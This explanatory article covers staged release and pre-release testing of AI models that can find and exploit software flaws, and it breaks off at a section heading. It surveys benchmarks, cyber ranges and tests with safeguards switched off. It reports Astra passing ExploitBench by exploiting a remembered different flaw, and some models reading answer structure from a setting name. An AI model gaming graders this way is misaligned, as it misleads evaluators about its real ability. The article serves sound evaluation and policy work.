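# Staged Release and Pre-Release Testing of AI Models That Can Find Software Vulnerabilities

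## What is staged release, and why does vulnerability discovery call for it?

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available to progressively larger groups of people, with each step depending on evidence about the model or on safeguards (measures that limit harmful use). A developer might keep a new model inside the company for some weeks, then give it to a few organisations it has vetted, and only later sell it to the public. The developer tests what the model can do before each step. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, used staged release for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them.

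The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Under the name Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could begin repairing important software before similar models became common. Whether this approach makes sense depends on how software flaws are discovered and how long it takes to get rid of them.

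### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, phone makers, browser makers and a supplier of hospital X-ray displays all build the same library into their products. A library is a piece of code that many programs share, and this one opens picture files. Years ago, one of its volunteer maintainers left out a check on the size a picture file gives for itself, so a file with a false size makes the library write data into memory that belongs to something else. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not allow. Until the maintainers learn about it, no fix exists, and security specialists call it a zero-day.

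An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here it would be a doctored picture that runs the sender's commands on any machine that opens it. A proof of concept shows only that the flaw is real and that its finder knows how to trigger it, for example with a picture that crashes the program.

Now suppose a researcher finds the flaw on 1 March and wants it fixed. She tells the maintainers privately and waits to publish until they have a fix or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled such reports, describes it as repeatedly asking who else should know, until the answer is no one. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies, recommends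 that the software maker acknowledge the report within two or three working days, then judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, let the researcher check it, and publish a notice with an identifier from the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

The deadline keeps a slow maintainer from leaving the report unaddressed for years. Ninety days is customary, according to TechTarget, though researchers disagree about what is reasonable. CISA and its partners point out that longer secrecy is not always safer, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently and each additional party that knows about it makes a leak more likely. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its own target to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

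On 20 April the maintainers publish a small patch that adds the missing check. The vulnerability is now a known flaw, or n-day, and in one respect it is more dangerous, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that this comparison used to be slow work for specialists, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

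A patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed. In the example, the phones update overnight and the browsers at their next restart, while the X-ray machines wait for the supplier's approval and then for the hospital's maintenance window in July. Specialists call this delay the patch gap, and in practice it is long. Even Microsoft's automatic service for business computers, which Xiao and colleagues consider fast, typically takes seven days to distribute a patch to 90% of enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers already use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through such flaws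 in 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The data come from 2025, so the backlog existed before Mythos Preview.

### One skill, two uses

A person who finds the missing check in the picture library learns the same thing whether she plans to report it or exploit it. The proof of concept that convinces the maintainers is also one of the hardest steps towards an exploit. Defensive and offensive skills overlap in AI models too. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at writing patches. An ability that can be used for both protection and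 harm is usually called a "dual-use capability".

A defender, however, has to fix every serious flaw on every machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. Suppose a company runs 500 computers, and each has a 99% chance of being patched by a given date. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 500 are patched is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. In practice they are not independent, because one administrator often updates hundreds of machines at once, but it is normal for some to be patched late.

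Defenders also have some advantages. A single patch protects everyone who installs it, and an attacker with an exploit must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Carlini and colleagues also point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a mainstay of defence. The researchers expect language models to become one too eventually, after a dangerous period in which attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies are careless about release. This forecast comes from employees of a company that sells such models. The analogy with fuzzers is reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how long the dangerous period will last.

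The short-term case for caution rests on how quickly these models can produce exploits. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 21 recent patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. The model built eight complete exploits, each taking an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, for about $2,000 apiece. They estimate that it would have finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic update schedule delivered the patches to any computer. If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, attackers can use it the same day, while defenders still have to find the flaws, report them, write patches and wait for users such as hospitals to install them. Giving the model to maintainers of important software first lets this work start earlier. The head start is the time between defenders' first access to a capability and attackers' access to an equal one. It helps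 only if defenders use it, and it ends when another developer's model catches up.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Staged release predates the worry about AI hacking. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It first released only a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. (The early announcements gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) In May OpenAI began calling this staged release and said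 it gave people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society, and see what each step had done before the next. Selected outside researchers could study the larger versions in the meantime.

Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

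The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have helped, or there may have been little to prevent. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions at the time. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, called the exercise a useful experiment. Others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

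Each step was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the weights (the file that holds a model's parameters) for anyone to download. After releasing one size, it could still hold back the next.

### The range of release options

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, observes that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Users send requests to the developer's servers through a controlled interface, and the developer decides who may use the model and for what, watches for abuse, and stops users from altering or copying it. Shevlane argues that sharing selected pieces of a dual-use technology cannot provide this control, because recipients never know enough for the good uses while knowing too little for the bad ones. Recipients can also pass the information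 on, and nobody can take it back.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale of six release levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code also public. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a movement along the other levels. At several levels, developers also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to approved users. For models that can find vulnerabilities, five options matter most.

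| Release option | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use on its own systems | The model and every rule around it | The whole model, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Vetted partners, through a controlled interface | Which partners use the model, and how | Safeguards, usage limits and the list of partners | One partner's access, or everyone's |
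| General release, through a product or programming interface | Activity on every account, mostly with automated monitoring | Safeguards and limits for all users at once | An account, a particular ability or the whole model |
| Downloadable weights for approved recipients | Who received a copy, and little after that | Later versions only | Nothing reliably, since recipients can pass copies on |
| Downloadable weights for anyone | Only what users choose to make public | Later versions only | Nothing |

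The biggest change comes between the third and fourth rows, when the weights become public. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban users or recall the model, and anyone with the file can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The institute also lists benefits of open weights, including private use with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to special tasks, and kinds of safety research that require the weights. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on the institute's hacking tests.

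Even when a developer hosts the model itself, withdrawing access only prevents future use. If a customer has used the model to write an exploit, closing the account does not delete the exploit. A leak can also make a model more widely available than its developer intended. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to Solaiman.

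In security, the blast radius is the number of people and systems that could be harmed if someone misuses a capability or a safeguard fails. It grows with each row of the table. With internal use, the danger comes from staff, thieves, and the model's own actions on any system it can reach during a test. With vetted partners, it also comes from a few dozen organisations and whoever breaks into them. After general release, a trick that gets past the safeguards may work for every customer until the developer notices and blocks it, and with public weights nobody can block it. The blast radius also depends on how many people use the flawed software and how fast they patch it, because one person with an exploit for the picture library could reach every unpatched phone that uses the library. A release decision controls how many people can use the model, but it can only give others more time to patch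 the software.

The objection to this control is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Solaiman treats the tension between concentrating power and limiting risk as the central difficulty of release. Shevlane suggests that outside bodies could make the decisions about access, or that governments could regulate them. Anthropic itself made the decision about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

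### From 2019 to 2026

Commentators quickly drew comparisons with GPT-2. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Willison, an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising, but thought the restriction was warranted. Willison had looked up one of the flaws Anthropic described, in the operating system OpenBSD, and found the recent fix surrounded by code about 27 years old. Maintainers of other large projects were also reporting large numbers of AI-written bug reports, which had suddenly become good.

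The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks. Delaying that model in 2019 gave people time to think, but they couldn't use the time to write and install a patch for misleading text, as they can for a software flaw. The method has also changed. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, while Anthropic staged Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by audience and safeguards. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, by Nolan (2026), reports the general release of Fable 5 in June. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners, and only Fable 5 carried safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label requests or outputs as allowed or disallowed. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in May with a limited preview of a specialised security model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*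 (2026).

The main events of 2026, in order:

- 7 April: Claude Mythos Preview, for Project Glasswing partners only (Anthropic)
- 7 May: GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview (OpenAI)
- 2 June: US executive order on AI
- 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for the public, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners (Anthropic)
- July: security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models
- 3 September: GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI)
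- 5 November: GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI)
- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic)

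## How do developers test whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities?

A developer has to find out what a model can do before deciding who may use it. For hacking, the abilities that matter are finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Carlini and colleagues recall that a month before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed about fifteen benchmarks in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

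Developers and outside testers use exercises that range from short puzzles to break-ins on simulated company networks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a report on the model's test results and safeguards, covers most of that range. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it began to release Astra. The card compares Astra throughout with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

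OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, and classifiers add a further check. With these safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that it refused to help. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for instance, Astra scored 48% before the company adjusted for refusals and 63% after. The outside group that tested Astra's biology skills did so with the production classifiers off, to bring out as much ability as possible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also disabled the cyber safeguards when it tested Astra.

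The hidden ability matters even if ordinary customers can't reach it, because someone may steal a copy of the model or find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Approved defenders also get a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) charts results for the version of Astra that members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, would get, rather than the default version.

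Removing refusals is one part of what testers call elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model. The model also needs good tools and enough tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, which testers usually limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over time, and that this limit understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would do better with more. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

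### Puzzles with a hidden flag

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, behind a weakness they put into a program or server. The model gets access to the target and some ordinary tools, and it succeeds if it submits the flag. A computer can check the answer at once, so testers can run many of these challenges with little effort.

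AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. When AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that model scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

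These puzzles are becoming too easy for the best models. Anthropic writes in the system card for Mythos Preview that it ran the model ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four competitions. The model solved every challenge every time, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer measures its best models well enough. For the same reason, OpenAI dropped its own capture-the-flag set before testing Astra.

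To learn more from its narrow tasks, AISI recorded or estimated how long each would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The suite's tasks are too short to show the limits of these models' ability.

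### Known flaws in real software

Competition puzzle writers make sure that each puzzle has a solution of reasonable length, but a real program may not have one. Developers have therefore turned to benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them) built from flaws that people found in widely used software and have since fixed.

CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can find and reproduce a past flaw in an open-source project from a general description of it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 across 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI used for Astra, contains 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run the code in web pages. The model has to produce a proof of concept, which an automated grader runs on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the engine to check whether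 it triggers the specified flaw.

OpenAI found that this grader often could not tell which part of the code was responsible, which limited the maximum possible score. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the proof of concept from working. Grading is a large part of the work in all these tests because a crash is easy to detect but it is hard to identify what caused it.

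#### ExploitBench

A proof of concept does not show that a model can do harm. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a complete exploit. It uses 41 flaws that had already been fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. V8 has strong built-in defences, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws in the version it currently deploys.

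In OpenAI's runs, the model received the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description of the flaw, both versions of the program and standard debugging tools, but no proof of concept. The benchmark divides the process of building an exploit into 16 steps, which a program checks automatically. At the lower end, the model reaches the faulty code and makes the engine misbehave or crash. Further up, it gains some control over the engine's memory, first within a walled-off area and then beyond it. At the top, it achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning it can run any code.

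OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and counts every step that it reaches in any of them. Code execution in a single attempt earns all 16 steps. Otherwise the score for the flaw is the number of steps divided by 16, and the final score is the average over the 41 flaws. Suppose a model achieves code execution on 10 flaws, reaches 8 steps on another 20, and 2 steps on the remaining 11. Its score is

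(10 × 100% + 20 × 50% + 11 × 12.5%) / 41 ≈ 52%,

although it has complete exploits for only 24% of the flaws. Pooling five attempts also rewards a model that succeeds only now and then. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of reaching code execution, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Mythos Preview was the first model to get far up this ladder. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that it achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, over two versions of the test with three attempts each. Most other models stopped inside the walled-off area. For one flaw, where the published exploits worked only some of the time, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable one. Lee had once discussed the same approach privately with another specialist, and they had dismissed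 it as too complex.

Astra scored 100% in September, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting, meaning it achieved code execution at least once in every task. The previous model had scored 78.5%, according to the writer Alex Goryachev. OpenAI had adjusted its scoring and test setup since the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, and these changes raised scores slightly. OpenAI also thought Astra's result might be inflated, because its training data could have included information about some of the vulnerabilities.

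OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test, the "internal port", from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version. OpenAI says Astra still achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days in V8 during the test and used them in its exploits, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. Memory can't be assumed to explain the entire drop from 100% to 39%, since the new flaws are different and possibly harder, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to what Astra could do with future patches.

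#### ExploitGym, SRE-Bench and Anthropic's own tests

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers many programs besides V8. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions collected 520 flaws in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 of these tasks. For each task, the model gets the source code, the finished program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it has to run its own code on a separate target machine and bring back a newly generated flag. Partial progress earns no credit, and an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in. Testers can also turn some of the target's defences on or off.

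With those defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the original 898 tasks within two hours each, according to Cheng and colleagues. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags through unintended flaws, which don't count towards its score, although an attacker could use those flaws too. noze gives Astra's score as 42.4%, or about 368 tasks. This isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%, because OpenAI capped the number of tokens and set no time limit. Anthropic has since also reported ExploitBench and ExploitGym results for its later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two companies now share some tests, but their scores can be compared fairly only if both run the tests under the same limits.

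Much commercial software comes without source code, so OpenAI added SRE-Bench to test Astra on such programs. The benchmark contains 262 compiled programs made from 19 originals that its developers wrote privately, so no model can have seen them before. They include firmware, network software and malware that the model has to help remove. OpenAI counts a program as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% (260 programs) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% (180), and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens. Astra's score is so close to the maximum that this benchmark, too, can measure little further improvement.

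Anthropic's best-known result comes from a test on Firefox 147. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, along with the browser's JavaScript engine, but left out the sandbox (which confines code from web pages) and some other defences. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which it could do only by running its own code. It made five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. It wrote a working exploit in 181 attempts and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

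Nearly all of the 181 Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Picking out those two took some skill, since part of the task was to judge which crashes could be exploited. Anthropic then removed both flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after the removal. Anthropic guessed from a few transcripts that it had been recognising the two best flaws and then getting stuck on them.

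Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, so Anthropic can measure exploits of them in dollars. Its researchers simulated the contracts from 12 real thefts that became public after the training data of all the tested models ended. Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next-best model. Such a total depends heavily on how much money the few richest contracts held.

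### Unknown flaws in real software

Carlini and colleagues switched from benchmarks to real zero-days mainly because a model that finds a flaw nobody knew about can't be reproducing it from its training data.

One of Anthropic's regular tests covers about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. The model gets no information about whether a flaw exists or what it might be. A grader ranks the worst crash the model can cause on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It also reached the fifth level, complete control, on ten fully patched targets.

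The searches behind the April announcement were less formal. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, and asked Mythos Preview in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm these reliably and partly because the team knew them well. Their results therefore provide less evidence about other kinds of flaw.

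Human specialists check the serious findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. In the first 198 reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the total is a fairer measure of the cost of finding it because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

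Mythos Preview discovered a memory error in software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate from one another, but it could not turn the error into a working exploit. Outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims in April because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of documents describing some of its unpublished findings. Once the documents are public, anyone can confirm that they existed when the fingerprints were published and have not changed since.

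OpenAI's Sandbox Bench falls between a benchmark and an open search. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software the company uses to contain running code, read files and filter network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so OpenAI does not name the programs. It says its security does not depend on any of them alone. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. In the spring, outside testers had given Mythos Preview a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, and it found no new way to escape.

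#### OpenAI's expert-supervised trials

For its most demanding tests, OpenAI set Astra against a widely used browser and the kernel of a widely used operating system, both hardened, meaning set up with extra protection against attack. OpenAI's experts supervised the work in a laboratory, but they could step in only for safety and to confirm results, because OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do alone. They could not suggest ideas, point the model at a promising part of the program or stop it from wasting days on a dead end, as a specialist would in ordinary AI-assisted research.

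Astra received the source code, finished copies of the software, a few common research tools and an initial prompt stating the goal. It could use the web and delegate work to up to 64 subagents. To succeed, Astra had to produce a working exploit based on previously unknown flaws.

Astra spent 29 hours on the browser. It found several unknown flaws and chained exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then noticed that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. Afterwards Astra wrote reports and patches, and OpenAI informed the maintainers.

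The mistake with the browser copy shows why people still need to check such results by hand, since an automatic grader would have accepted the first exploit. These trials strongly influenced OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale of hacking ability. But they cover only two targets, and outsiders can examine little while OpenAI withholds the products' names and how the exploits work.

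#### Irregular's outside tests

OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware of the kind anyone can buy. The model gets an objective that the testers can verify. They plant no flaw and plan no route, and depending on the challenge it may have to discover something new or exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by the difficulty that the company had predicted:

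| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well these models do. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile phone. These flaws vary widely in seriousness. The database flaw let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. The phone flaw let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. The browser exploit would need a further flaw to matter in practice, because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

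Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. Astra completed nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed six, with an average of 27%. On a set of 22 short tasks, Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This may matter because an intruder in a well-run company has to stay unnoticed for some time.

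Irregular's and OpenAI's results on hardened targets seem to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's trials had web access and a large team of agents working for more than a day. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. With so little public detail about the targets, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the targets and how much from elicitation.

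### Simulated company networks

An exploit is only one part of a break-in. An intruder usually also has to look around the network, steal passwords, move between machines and get round obstacles. To test whether a model can do all this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where the model attempts a multi-step attack.

"The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish. Digital Watch reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

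Counting steps distinguishes a model that nearly succeeded from one that got stuck at the beginning, and can also show where a model failed. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that includes computers like those that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6. A developer that tests an early version may therefore underestimate the one it releases a few weeks later.

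Both networks were easy targets because AISI had planted weaknesses in them, nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had got inside, but that the results did not show whether it could attack a well-defended one.

The institute then spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the usual defensive recommendations and has no deliberate way in, so a model has to find a route that the network's builders had not planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from December. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help during every completed run,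 while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to a single run, which cost about $50. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

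Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real company with the same equipment. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders. A security team that noticed an intruder could cut off a machine or change a stolen password, and would have many chances to do so over 15 hours.

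## How far can these tests be trusted?

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company network in some ways and possibly harder in others, so its result could overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. Most tests of hacking ability have the same problem. Scores can be too high because the model remembered the answer or nobody was defending the target, and too low because the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped it early. Testers have remedies for several of these problems, but some of the remedies stop working within months.

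### Scores that are too high

Contamination means that a model's training data included the answers to a test, or something close to them. Tests built from known flaws are especially prone to it, because the patches and often the exploits are on the internet. OpenAI found one case while running Astra on ExploitBench. Astra was given the description and patch for one flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full marks for any code execution, so the attempt received full marks. ExploitGym requires the model to use the intended flaw, and would have given the same attempt no credit.

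Remembering old flaws is of some use to attackers, since many real machines also run old software. But a model's ability to remember them shows little about what it could do with a flaw that became public last week, and nothing about whether it could find an undiscovered one. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes how the company designed its main test, points out that success on a known flaw can mix reasoning, adaptation and memory.

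The usual remedy is to test on newer or private material. When OpenAI replaced the old V8 flaws with recent ones, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. But later models may train on the new material too. Irregular therefore compares models only if they run at the same time on the same dated version of its test, called a snapshot. Runs in June and September on identical software are not comparable, because someone may have published a flaw in between.

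A test can also accidentally reveal information about its answers. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some interim versions of its models inferred from the words "single_true" in a setting's name that each question had exactly one right answer.

Weakly defended targets raise scores too. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no defenders, its machines had only patches from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and attacks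 from a foothold separately.

On the other hand, the network had no cloud systems and no real users, so the models had fewer ways in than a real intruder, who might trick an employee into giving up a password. Adding defenders would make the exercise more realistic but harder to repeat, since people respond differently each time. Irregular is considering a simpler approach, in which a model fails if it sets off specified alerts. This would test Astra's ability to avoid detection, which Irregular found to be its weakest area.

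### Scores that are too low

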